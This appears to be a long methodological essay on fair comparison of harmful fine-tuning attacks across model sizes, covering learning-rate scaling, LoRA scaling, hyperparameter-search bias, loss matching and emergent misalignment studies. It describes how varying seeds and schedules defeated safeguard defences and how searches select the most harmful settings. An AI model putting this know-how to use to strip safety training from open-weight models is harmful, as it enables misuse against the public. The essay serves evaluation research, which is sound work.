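Suppose the learning rate η is 0.0001 and the inputs have an average size of 1. One step shifts the output by about 0.10 at width 1,024 and by about 0.41 at width 4,096. The outputs are about equally large at both widths because developers start wider layers with smaller random weights. The wider layer needs a learning rate of 0.000025 to get the same 0.10 shift.

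*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) turned this reasoning into the maximal-update rule, a set of scalings under which a training step changes every layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. With Adam, the learning rate for hidden layers falls as 1/width, while the rate for the input word embeddings stays constant. The rule also shrinks the output layer's starting weights and changes a scaling factor inside attention.

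In the paper's experiments without the rule, the best learning rate for a small image classifier trained with plain gradient descent shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192. Training also diverged when settings tuned on a language model with 13 million parameters were copied to BERT-large, which has 350 million. With the rule, the copied settings beat the published baseline.

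They also found that under standard settings, when all models shared a small learning rate, wider models had lower training loss than narrower ones until the pattern failed at width 2,048. When the shared rate was large, wider models did worse. A team that trains every size at one rate could therefore conclude that large models learn faster or more slowly, depending on the rate.

### Limits of the rule for fine-tuning

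The rule assumes training from scratch, with control over the starting weights and a separate learning rate for each type of layer. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can't control how it was initialized and usually sets a single rate for all layers. Yang and colleagues point out that lowering this single rate as width increases is a poor substitute, because the word embeddings in a wide model then hardly learn. This may matter less in an attack that freezes the embeddings, as many LoRA runs do.

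The runs were also much longer than a typical attack. Settings transferred well between model sizes once training lasted about 5,000 steps, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein's attack took 43 steps. *Tensor Programs V* warns that transfer may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where overfitting limits performance and the right precautions against it depend on both model size and the amount of data.

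*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) isolates the effect of width by giving every model six Transformer blocks, so that widths of 1,024 and 4,096 correspond to 167 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Commercial model series also grow in depth. Qwen3-8B has a width of 4,096 and Qwen3-32B has a width of 5,120, but much of the larger model's extra size comes from additional layers. The 1/width rule would lower the learning rate by only 20% between them and does not cover the extra layers. Yang and colleagues found that settings transferred across depth in some architectures, but they had no theory to explain why.

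### How LoRA changes the calculation

LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A.

Here r is the rank, A has r rows and n columns, B has n rows and r columns, and α is a constant the experimenter picks. A usually starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the model is unchanged before the first step.

The product BA is a sum of r simple matrices, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected size of the first update does not depend on the rank. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines (2025) found such similar early learning curves at different ranks that they suspected a bug. Rank-stabilised LoRA divides by √r instead, to make training more stable at high ranks. With α = 32 and a rank of 32, the ordinary factor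 α/r is 1 and the rank-stabilised factor α/√r is 5.7. Two studies that report the same learning rate, rank and α may therefore have run attacks of quite different strengths if they scaled the product differently.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the rate should change with width. The layer's input first passes through A, which produces r intermediate values. Each entry of A moves by about η, and n of these changes add up, so each intermediate value grows by about ηn. The entries of B also move by about η. Adding over the r intermediate values and multiplying by the scaling factor s, which is α/r or α/√r, gives

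change ≈ s · r · n · η².

The rate appears squared because the experimenter trains both matrices. To hold the change constant, η must be proportional to 1/√(s·r·n). With the ordinary factor, s·r equals α, so the rate doesn't depend on the rank and falls as 1/√n. The LoRA rate should then halve when the width rises from 1,024 to 4,096, whereas the rate for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights directly, should fall to a quarter. With the rank-stabilised factor, the LoRA rate should also fall by about 16% each time the rank doubles.

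This derivation assumes a single trainable layer, a single training example, very large widths and ranks, and a simplified optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. The experiments mostly compare ranks within one model, so they test the predictions about rank far more directly than those about width. The best learning rate also depends on the starting values of A and B. If B starts random and A starts at zero, with a fixed factor of 1, the theory gives the same 1/width rule as for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best rate in that set-up was less than a tenth of the best rate in the ordinary one.

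At equal rank, the adapter (the trained pair of matrices) is still smaller relative to a wider model's weights, but this is a disadvantage only if the adapter has too few parameters for what it has to learn.

A short attack seems unlikely to exceed a LoRA adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the information in typical fine-tuning data at around 1 bit per token. An attack with 6,000 examples of 300 tokens would then contain at most about 1.8 million bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, enough to store about 6 million bits. The storage estimate comes from artificial data and very long training, so it is weak evidence about how fast an adapter learns. It is still consistent with Turner, Soligo and colleagues' finding that rank-1 LoRA is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

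The choice of layers to adapt can matter more than the share of parameters trained. In the same experiments, an adapter with 250 million parameters in the attention layers did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Raising the rank for larger models would equalise the share they train, but it would not correct for adapters that cover important layers in one architecture and miss them in another.

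### What learning-rate sweeps found

Schulman and colleagues also trained 14 Llama and Qwen models on an instruction-following dataset at a range of rates, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and looked for the rate that gave the lowest loss. LoRA needed about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, and this ratio did not depend on model size. The effect of width differed between the two families. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, part of the documentation for the company's fine-tuning service, summarises the results as

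rate = 0.00005 × M × (2000 / H)^P,

where H is the model's width and M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent P is 0.781 for Llama and 0.0775 for Qwen. The table compares this fit with the theoretical rules for a fourfold increase in width.

| Rule | Rate at width 4,096, as a share of the rate at 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Maximal-update rule, full fine-tuning | 25% |
| Theory for ordinary LoRA | 50% |
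| Thinking Machines' fit, Llama | 34% |
| Thinking Machines' fit, Qwen | 90% |

Theory predicts different exponents for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but one exponent fitted both. Theory also gives no reason for Llama and Qwen to differ. Schulman and colleagues tried to derive the ratio of LoRA to full fine-tuning learning rates and got the width divided by 2α. For a width of 4,096 and their α of 32, that ratio is 64, but the sweeps gave 10. They say they have no adequate explanation.

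Part of the difference between families may come from how flat the loss curve is near the best rate. Rates from the formula gave losses within 0.5% of the best found by exhaustive sweeps. When the curve is this flat, an exponent can be quite wrong without raising the loss much, and noise can determine which rate gives the lowest loss.

Later sweeps support this reading. In Thinking Machines' *SL Hyperparameters*, the best LoRA rate rose with size, from 0.0004 for a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters to 0.001 for one with 120 billion. For the larger model, however, the held-out loss was 0.4767 nats at 0.001 and 0.4776 at 0.0004, and the lower rate did slightly better on the training data. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, by far the largest of the three, also did best at 0.0004. *SL Hyperparameters* reports only three or four combinations of rate and rank for each model.

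Misalignment may vary with the learning rate even when the loss barely does. Zhang and colleagues found that differences in alignment between learning-rate schedules shrank steadily as they sampled more answers, which is what we would expect if the differences were sampling noise. This offers some reassurance, but the result covers only one setup and does not show that larger and smaller models tolerate the same changes in rate.

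A published learning rate may not suit a run of a different length. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and LoRA learns more slowly at first than its nominal rate suggests. For runs under about 100 steps, Schulman and colleagues suggest 15 times the full fine-tuning rate instead of 10, though they describe the evidence as anecdotal. If they are right, a rate tuned on a run of several hundred steps would be about a third too low for a 43-step attack.

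### A shared, scaled or tuned rate

Using the same learning rate for every model is the easiest policy to reproduce, and for some model families it may do little harm. According to Thinking Machines' formula, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 lowers the best rate by only 5% for Qwen but by 42% for Llama. The best rate for the 8-billion-parameter Llama would then be about 1.7 times the best rate for the 70-billion-parameter one.

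It is hard to predict which way this would bias the comparison. A somewhat high rate may make the larger model learn the attack sooner and look more susceptible. A much higher rate may make its answers incoherent, and many studies discard incoherent answers before calculating a misalignment rate.

Scaling the learning rate by a rule avoids a separate search for each model and lets the experimenter fix every rate before seeing any results. But the wrong rule biases the comparison. Suppose a team applies the 1/width rule to two Qwen models with widths of 1,024 and 4,096. The larger model gets 25% of the smaller one's rate, but the fit suggests 90%, which is 3.6 times as high. The attack on the larger model will probably be weaker as a result, and the team might wrongly conclude that larger models resist misalignment better.

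The alternative is to try several rates on every model, which can change a study's conclusion. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, many of them with substantial reported improvements over it. The methods worked best in different ranges of learning rate, and once each had a well-tuned rate, their best results were within 1–2% of one another. Improvements measured under a single configuration may therefore have come from a rate that happened to suit the new method. A trend across model sizes measured at a single rate could likewise reflect how well that rate suits each size.

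Lee and colleagues attribute the different ranges to the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots. Curvature could also differ between an aligned checkpoint and its base version, and a rule based on width would miss this because the two have the same width. Tuning each model separately would account for the difference, but it takes more work. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) observe in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* that teams typically have to rediscover such settings for every new model and dataset.

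### Tuning for loss or for misalignment

One way to tune the learning rate is to choose the rate that gives the lowest attack loss on held-out examples. The experimenter can then fix the rate before measuring misalignment, so the choice does not depend on the outcome under study. Loss is also much less noisy than a judge's scores on a few hundred answers, because it is averaged over many thousands of tokens. The chosen runs may still end at different losses, and correcting for that requires another matching rule.

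The other option is to choose the rate that produces the most misalignment. This suits a worst-case question, such as how harmful a determined attacker could make each model. But the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the error grows as the experimenter tries more settings.

Suppose that two models are equally susceptible, that every setting works equally well on both, and that random variation between runs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On average, the best of 5 runs will be 4.7 points above the true rate, and the best of 40 will be 8.6 points above it. A training run on a 70-billion-parameter model costs about nine times as much as one on an 8-billion-parameter model, so a team with a fixed budget might well try 40 settings on the small model and 5 on the large. The small model would then look about 4 points more susceptible,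 even though both are equally susceptible.

Repeating the winning run with new seeds and new test questions removes this error, but a shorter search is still less likely to find the most damaging settings. Yang and colleagues repeated entire searches 25 times on a translation task and found that short searches could match longer ones but were much less reliable. With five trials on the full-size model, a quarter of the searches ended with a translation score of 33.6 or lower, and the best reached 35.5. When they used the same compute for 64 trials on a smaller model and transferred the settings, the lowest quarter ended at about 35.3 or below, and the best again reached 35.5.

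Giving some models fewer trials can also bias a search for the learning rate with the lowest loss, because those models may end up with a poorly chosen rate and a weaker attack. The obvious remedy is to give every model the same number of trials over an equally wide range. Testing rates somewhat above and below the chosen one would show whether the ranking of models depends on the exact choice.

### How far seeds and settings can move a result

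An earlier dispute about defences shows how large these effects can be. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two defences meant to keep a model safe even when someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. The first, RepNoise, had done well in its original tests. Those tests kept the training examples in a fixed order and had no other randomness, so each attack produced a single number.

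Qi and colleagues reran the tests with the same model, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and used five seeds. The published figures fell within the range they observed. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

The second defence, TAR, was meant to keep a model from recovering hazardous biology knowledge. On a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, its developers reported that two attacks left accuracy at about that level and a third raised it to about 45%. Over five seeds, each of the three attacks raised accuracy above 60% at least once. With a single run per attack, the defence could have looked effective or ineffective depending on the seed.

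Changing the learning-rate schedule altered the outcome even when the peak rate stayed the same. TAR caused the loss to jump in the first few steps, which sometimes made the attack fail. A longer warm-up (the phase in which the rate rises to its peak) followed by a gradual decline mostly removed the jump, and the attack then succeeded consistently. Using different training software with the same settings also changed the results. For an earlier version of TAR, changing the prompt format and the way answers were read raised measured accuracy from about 25% to over 45% with no further training.

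Ordinary models probably vary less between seeds, since the instability at the start of training seems to have been part of how TAR worked. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) raises the concern that any comparison of two fine-tuned models' safety, not just a test of a defence, might not hold with a different seed or a second epoch. A study with one run per model cannot check this, so a difference of a few points between model sizes is weak evidence.

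### Per-model searches in TamperBench

*TamperBench* applies the tuning policy on a larger scale. The team ran 40 trials of nearly every attack on each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. An automated search chose the learning rate from a range spanning a factor of 1,000, along with the number of steps, the schedule, the prompt format and, for LoRA, the rank. The team selected the trial with the highest harmfulness score among those that reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by no more than 10% of its original level.

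Without such a limit, the search can select attacks that severely damage the model's capabilities. The most harmful setting for Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%. The exact limit also affects comparisons between sizes. When the team relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The search also chose the number of steps, from 16 to 1,024, so the final scores measure the worst attack found for each model rather than how susceptible each model is to attacks of equal strength.

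After this tuning, the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all had similar average scores across malicious attacks, between 0.82 and 0.85 out of 1. Base and post-trained versions did not differ consistently. Qwen3-4B scored 0.76, below its base version's 0.84, whereas the post-trained Llama models usually scored higher than their base versions, most clearly at 1 billion parameters.

The preliminary tests on larger models used 30 search trials instead of 40. If random variation were the only concern, the best of 40 runs would exceed the best of 30 by just half a point on average, given the standard deviation of 4 points from the earlier example. The difference in data may have mattered more, since the main sweeps used 1,350 examples and the LoRA attack on the larger models used 64. If the scores for the smaller models come from the main sweeps, the larger models reached slightly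 higher harmfulness under LoRA with far less data.

Among the smaller models, scores still differed by size even though each model had its own learning-rate search. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across malicious attacks, and Qwen3-8B-Base had 0.84. The score combines whether a model refuses with how specific and convincing its answers are. The two models refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time, so most of the gap came from the quality of their answers. The small model had lost its safeguards almost as completely as the large one, but it was less capable of giving a detailed harmful answer.

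## Matching how far the training loss has fallen

Two attack runs can end at different losses even when each model has a well-tuned learning rate. Matching on the loss removes that difference by letting the number of steps vary.

The experimenter should measure loss on held-out attack data, meaning prompts and harmful answers that come from the same dataset but were not used in training. Loss on the training examples also falls when a model memorises them. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorise faster, so if models are matched on training loss, more of the larger models' improvement may fail to carry over to new prompts.

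### Four versions of the rule

Let L0 be a model's held-out attack loss before the attack, L its loss at the checkpoint under comparison, and Lmin the lowest loss it could reach on such data, or its floor. The experimenter can hold any of these equal:

- the final loss, L
- the absolute reduction, L0 − L
- the proportional reduction, (L0 − L) / L0
- the fitted fraction, f = (L0 − L) / (L0 − Lmin)

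In this example, a small model starts at a loss of 1.2 nats per token with a floor of 0.7, and a large one starts at 0.9 with a floor of 0.6. The small model trains until its loss is 0.9. The table shows the loss at which the large model must stop to match it.

| Quantity held equal | Small model's value | Large model stops at | Large model's fitted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 0.90 nats | 0.90 nats | 0 |
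| Absolute reduction | 0.30 nats | 0.60 nats | 1.00 |
| Proportional reduction | 25% | 0.675 nats | 0.75 |
| Fitted fraction | 0.60 | 0.72 nats | 0.60 |

Matching on final loss gives the large model no training, so it will look perfectly robust. Matching on absolute reduction requires training it down to its loss floor, which it may approach only after a very long run, so it will probably look fragile. The apparent effect of size could therefore change sign between the first two rows of the table, even though the models are the same.

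An equal absolute reduction has a simple meaning. Loss is a logarithm, so a fall of 0.3 nats multiplies the typical probability of an answer token by about 1.35, from 0.30 to 0.41 for the small model and from 0.41 to 0.55 for the large one. Proportional reduction is harder to defend. It is the fitted fraction with the floor set to zero, and no model can get near zero loss on new examples, because there are many ways to word a piece of bad advice. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require estimating a floor.

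Final loss and absolute reduction also depend on the tokeniser. If one model family splits an answer into 300 tokens and another into 333, and both give the whole answer the same probability, their losses might be 0.90 and 0.81 nats per token. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LLMs on the Line* by measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token. The proportional reduction and the fitted fraction don't need this correction because the unit cancels.

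### Estimating the floor

The direct way to find Lmin is to keep training until the held-out loss stops falling. On a dataset of a few thousand examples, this loss will usually reach a minimum and then rise as the model starts to memorise. If the run is too short or the learning rate is poor, the estimate of Lmin will be too high, and the model will look closer to its minimum loss than it is.

The alternative is to train on subsets of different sizes and fit a curve to the final losses. *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning* (2024) used the form

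L(D) = A / D^β + E,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the same kind of curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens. E differs between models and tasks. Parameter count alone does not determine it either: *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) reports that fine-tuning loss also depends on such things as the number of layers and attention heads, and therefore fits a separate curve for each model. A team that measured the floor of an 8-billion-parameter model could not safely extrapolate it to the 70-billion version.

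A long run estimates the lowest loss a model can reach with the available attack data, while E estimates the loss it could reach with unlimited data of the same kind. The first is the more natural floor for an attack with a fixed dataset, but the same method has to be used for every model.

Fitted estimates of the loss floor can be badly wrong. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) compared several independent fits to pre-training losses, each based on 128 runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the loss floor varied wildly. Such estimates become reliable only once the curve has visibly begun to flatten. The stated uncertainty may be wrong too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) tried to replicate a 2022 fit of loss against model and data size. They calculated that confidence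 intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 experiments, whereas the original team had probably run fewer than 500.

If the estimated floor is off by a small amount δ, the fitted fraction is off by about

f × δ / (L0 − Lmin).

The error is therefore larger for a model that starts close to its floor. In the earlier example, the two models were matched at a fitted fraction of 0.60. If the true floor is 0.65 for both, instead of the fitted 0.7 for the small model and 0.6 for the large one, their true fractions are 0.55 and 0.72. An error of 0.05 nats in each floor thus produces a sizeable difference in attack strength between models that seemed matched. With a target of 0.20, the same errors would give 0.18 and 0.24. Matches early in training are therefore less sensitive to errors in the floor, although an attack that has gone only a fifth of the way may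 not have misaligned either model yet. Repeating the comparison with the highest and lowest plausible floors would show whether the conclusion depends on them.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) normalised losses in a closely related way in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained models with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict images and chess moves. They subtracted an estimated irreducible loss from each training curve, then divided the result by its value at the end of the run. The curves for different model sizes became nearly identical when plotted against the share of the run completed. The curves no longer matched when the value subtracted was far from the estimated irreducible loss.

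In another experiment by Qiu and colleagues, with simpler networks, using the same learning rate at every width also stopped the curves from lining up, even among the small networks, whose final losses hardly changed. Before measuring any misalignment, someone planning an attack could check the learning rates in a similar way by plotting fitted fraction against the share of the run completed. However, Qiu and colleagues increased the length of their runs with model size, so curves that don't line up in a fixed-length attack don't necessarily mean that the learning rates are wrong.

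They also used a single floor for all model sizes. The fitted fraction gives each model its own floor, which can mislead when a small model levels off early, as the small models in *Why Larger Models Learn More* did on rare tasks. At 0.7 nats, the small model in the example above has a fitted fraction of 1, but it has completed only 83% of the fall to the large model's floor of 0.6. Separate floors therefore treat both models as finished even though the small one has learned less. A shared floor avoids this, but the experimenter can then compare the models only up to 83%. I would report results for both kinds of floor where they differ much.

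### Why two checkpoints start at different losses

Starting losses differ between model sizes partly because larger models predict most text better, so a low starting loss can result from capability. They also differ between the base and alignment-trained checkpoints of one model, where two influences affect the loss in opposite directions.

Familiarity with the chat format (the markers between turns, the layout and the tone) lowers the aligned checkpoint's loss. When Zhang and colleagues tested pre-trained models, they had to rewrite the prompts in plain question-and-answer form because those models had no instruction training. A base model's starting loss depends on formatting choices like this one.

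Reluctance to give harmful answers raises the aligned checkpoint's loss on them, and some defences raise it deliberately. *Antibody* (2026) describes an alignment method that keeps the loss on harmful answers high so that the model refuses. The method also flattens the loss around that point, which weakens the influence of harmful examples in later fine-tuning. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) explains that another defence, Booster, adds a term to the training objective that slows the fall in harmful loss.

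Matching on loss would give a Booster-trained model extra steps until its loss had fallen as far as an undefended model's. The comparison would then leave out the protection that Booster provides. This is reasonable for studying how a model behaves once it has learned the harmful data, but it would be misleading for measuring how long a defence holds.

The two influences on starting loss can also cancel, and the result is more deceptive than an obvious difference. Imagine answers in which 30% of the tokens carry format and 70% carry harmful content:

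| | Base checkpoint | Aligned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on format tokens | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Loss on harmful-content tokens | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Average loss | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Any of the four versions of the rule can mislead here, even though the starting losses are almost equal. Suppose we train both checkpoints to an average loss of 0.75. The base checkpoint can reach that by learning only the format, with its loss on format tokens falling from 1.40 to 0.40 and its loss on the harmful content unchanged. For the aligned checkpoint, predicting the format perfectly would lower the average by only 0.09, so its loss on the harmful content has to fall by at least 0.23 nats. If the aligned checkpoint then gives more misaligned answers, the likely reason is that it received more of the harmful part of the attack.

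### Splitting the loss into format and harmful content

The remedy is to report the two parts separately. If w is the share of format tokens, the average loss is

L = w × L_format + (1 − w) × L_harm,

and the experimenter can calculate the fitted fraction from L_harm alone.

Someone still has to decide which tokens carry the harmful content. This is fairly easy for code when a secure and an insecure answer to the same request share most of their lines, because the harmful content is in the tokens that differ. But good and bad medical advice may have hardly a sentence in common, so comparing them token by token won't work.

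A team could address this with a control copy like those of Domingues and colleagues, trained on the same prompts with good answers. The team would measure both copies' loss on the same held-out harmful answers. Any fall in the control copy's loss must come from format and subject matter, since it never saw a harmful answer. If the attacked copy's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.90 nats and the control copy's falls from 1.20 to 1.02, then 0.18 of the 0.30 nats is general familiarity and about 0.12 is specific to the harmful content. The 0.12 is probably a slight overestimate, because training on good advice can also make bad advice less likely.

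Research on pre-training gives some reason to expect that the split will matter. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, tracked the loss on individual tokens and found that those whose loss had stopped changing after the first 10% of training were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. In an attack, too, the early fall in average loss may come largely from tokens with little harmful content. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that open models with the same average loss on a task's validation data can still perform differently on the task. It attributes this to some tokens revealing much more about an ability than others.

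Discarding the format tokens would be a mistake, however, because format also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as short programs and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. They also reformatted a dataset of unpopular aesthetic tastes. Misalignment dropped in every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average. This complicates comparisons of base and aligned checkpoints, which may need different prompt formats to work properly. Attacking both checkpoints in both formats would at least show how much the format matters.

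Even the length of the answers can have a large effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of harmless examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. When the team evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. A model's habits about length affect the loss mainly at the token that ends the answer, one among hundreds, so two models with the same average loss could easily differ in how long their answers tend to be.

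### What pre-training research found about equal loss

The idea that models behave alike at equal loss comes from research on pre-training. Xia and colleagues measured average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks for checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and share the same training data and tokeniser. Larger models did better at the same number of training steps, but smaller models, except the very smallest, did better at the same compute. When the team plotted accuracy against perplexity (the exponential of the loss), the curves for different sizes largely overlapped.

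One would expect that pattern if size affected accuracy only through learning speed, but there were exceptions. Xia and colleagues generated text from the difference between a small and a large model's predictions, choosing words to which the small model gave a higher probability than the large model did. Small models kept improving at predicting this text as they trained, while large ones improved at first and then got worse. The models therefore differed at equal perplexity, even though their test scores were the same.

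Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the same overlap in models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 English and Chinese test sets. On four of the harder sets, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. If misalignment has a threshold like this, two models with almost the same loss will behave very differently when the threshold lies between them. A small error in matching their losses would then look like a large effect of model size.

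Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, each with its own learning-rate schedule, so that the rate reached its minimum at the end of every run. Attack studies that match on loss must also choose between stopping runs partway through a schedule and letting each schedule finish. Loss often falls noticeably as the learning rate decays, so a fast learner stopped halfway through its schedule and a slow one stopped at the end can have the same loss for different reasons. Giving each model a schedule that ends at the target loss avoids this but takes more runs.

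Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) provided the main evidence against the equal-loss rule in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated artificial text with a known minimum loss and trained models of many sizes until their losses were close to that minimum. The larger models still had more useful internal representations. On a classification task for each of three datasets, a simple classifier trained on those representations improved by 2.0 to 6.9% as model size increased, while the pre-training loss stayed nearly the same.

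Size was only one of the causes. Liu and colleagues trained one model normally and another of the same size with an added objective meant to worsen its performance on later tasks. Their losses were 3.204 and 3.206 nats, but their accuracy on one task was 89.9% and 83.1%. Some models also kept improving on later tasks after their pre-training loss had stopped falling.

The proposed explanation is flatness, or how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Random noise in training tends to move a model towards flatter solutions, and these transferred better to new tasks. A large network can compute anything a small one can, for instance by setting the extra weights to zero, and it can also reach flatter solutions that the small network cannot represent.

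Du and colleagues replied that this theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are usually far from it. They also noted that they had tested models by prompting, without any fine-tuning. The first point is a good defence of the equal-loss rule in pre-training, but it may not apply to attacks. Attack datasets are small and narrow, and Zhang and colleagues report that in some of their runs the loss dropped quickly and then levelled off. They also saw alignment scores fluctuate more when the training loss was low. When the loss is close to its minimum, a model's behaviour can keep changing over many steps while the loss barely changes, so matching is probably more informative at an intermediate fitted fraction.

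Later tests mostly support the rule within one training corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another through the curve

L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are floors. Changing the model size or the optimiser settings barely moved this curve, and changing the architecture moved it only slightly, but changing the pre-training data shifted it substantially. The outcome here is the loss on correct answers to test questions, which is a step short of behaviour. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) got closer by including accuracy on five benchmarks. Runs at all scales, with several ways of stretching limited data, fell on one curve against validation loss.

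Two other results are less encouraging. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step. The version with the best pre-training loss, 2.609 nats, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than versions at 2.621 and 2.706. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear law in only 39% of cases. That is weaker evidence against matching, since models of all sizes could share a curve that isn't linear. But they also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

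In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues conclude that loss can stand in for capability as long as the data stay fixed. For fine-tuning attacks, this favours comparing sizes within one family, where the developer probably used much the same corpus throughout. There is less support for comparing Llama with Qwen, or a base checkpoint with its aligned version, which has by definition trained on additional data.

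Applying these studies to attacks still requires a large extrapolation. The studies relate loss on broad text to performance on many tasks, whereas attack loss is measured on a narrow dataset and the experimenter wants to predict behaviour far outside it.

### What a model may have learned at a given loss

Loss on bad medical advice can fall for at least three reasons. The model may memorise the training answers, learn a narrow rule to give bad advice on medical questions, or acquire a general disposition to give harmful answers. Measuring loss on held-out data removes most of the effect of memorising, because memorised answers help little with new questions. It cannot separate the narrow rule from the general disposition, because the held-out questions are also medical and both predict bad answers to them.

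Liu and colleagues worked out a small mathematical example of this problem. In a language made only of opening and closing brackets, a network has to fill in one missing bracket. It can count brackets, or it can combine many random features that happen to give the right result. Both solutions have perfect loss, but only counting helps with a new task, measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string is. They proved that the flattest solution transfers to the new task with high probability.

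Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions for misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They could teach a model to give bad advice in one domain only, using a KL penalty that discouraged changes elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues summarise the outcome as showing that the general solution is much easier to achieve, on measures of efficiency and stability. It was more efficient because it reached a lower loss for a given parameter norm, which is the overall size of the change to the weights. It was more stable because it was better at keeping its loss low when the weights were disturbed.

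This would explain why loss and broad misalignment usually move together. If the general solution lowers the loss with a smaller change to the weights, ordinary training will tend to reach it first. But the narrow solution also exists, so two models with equal loss may not be equally misaligned. Both could reach a fitted fraction of 0.6, one by becoming harmful in general and the other by becoming harmful only about medicine.

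If larger models are more likely to learn the general solution, they will be more misaligned at equal loss. I would count this as a real difference in susceptibility, the kind that matching on loss should reveal. A gap is an artefact if it arises because one model's fall in loss came from learning the chat format. The average loss is the same in both cases, which is another reason to split it into components.

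Within a single model, alignment tended to be higher when loss was higher across the 29 learning-rate schedules that Zhang and colleagues tried with risky financial advice. Some runs were more aligned than others with higher loss, by up to 14.4 points out of 100 on 24 questions about harmful topics, but by at most 1.5 on the full set of 320. The correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on the full set and 0.51 on 200 general user questions, where loss accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between runs. Part of the remaining variation is probably noise, because the scores on the general questions differed little between runs. In the slides that accompany the paper, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the schedules may have failed to reach a different kind of solution.

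Models may also differ in which questions draw out the misalignment. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after the attack, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The same question can lie at different distances from the same attack data in two models, so at equal loss one model may look more misaligned than the other on that question and less misaligned on a different one.

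Li and colleagues also question whether models acquire a single general disposition. Earlier work had extracted a direction in a model's activations that seemed to control misalignment and was similar whichever dataset had caused the misalignment. In an OLMo model, Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. But the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment.

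For that reason, an attack with a fitted fraction of 0.6 on insecure code and one with 0.6 on bad medical advice should not count as equally strong. Within one dataset, an experimenter can find out more about what each model has learned by also measuring its loss on harmful answers from other subjects, such as finance for a medical attack. If a model has learned only the narrow medical rule, its loss on those answers should fall little more than its control copy's does.

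## Matching divergence from the original model

Two models can predict the answers in the attack data equally well and still behave differently when they write their own answers. Matching on KL divergence addresses this by comparing each model's own responses with those of its original version.

### Definition and estimation

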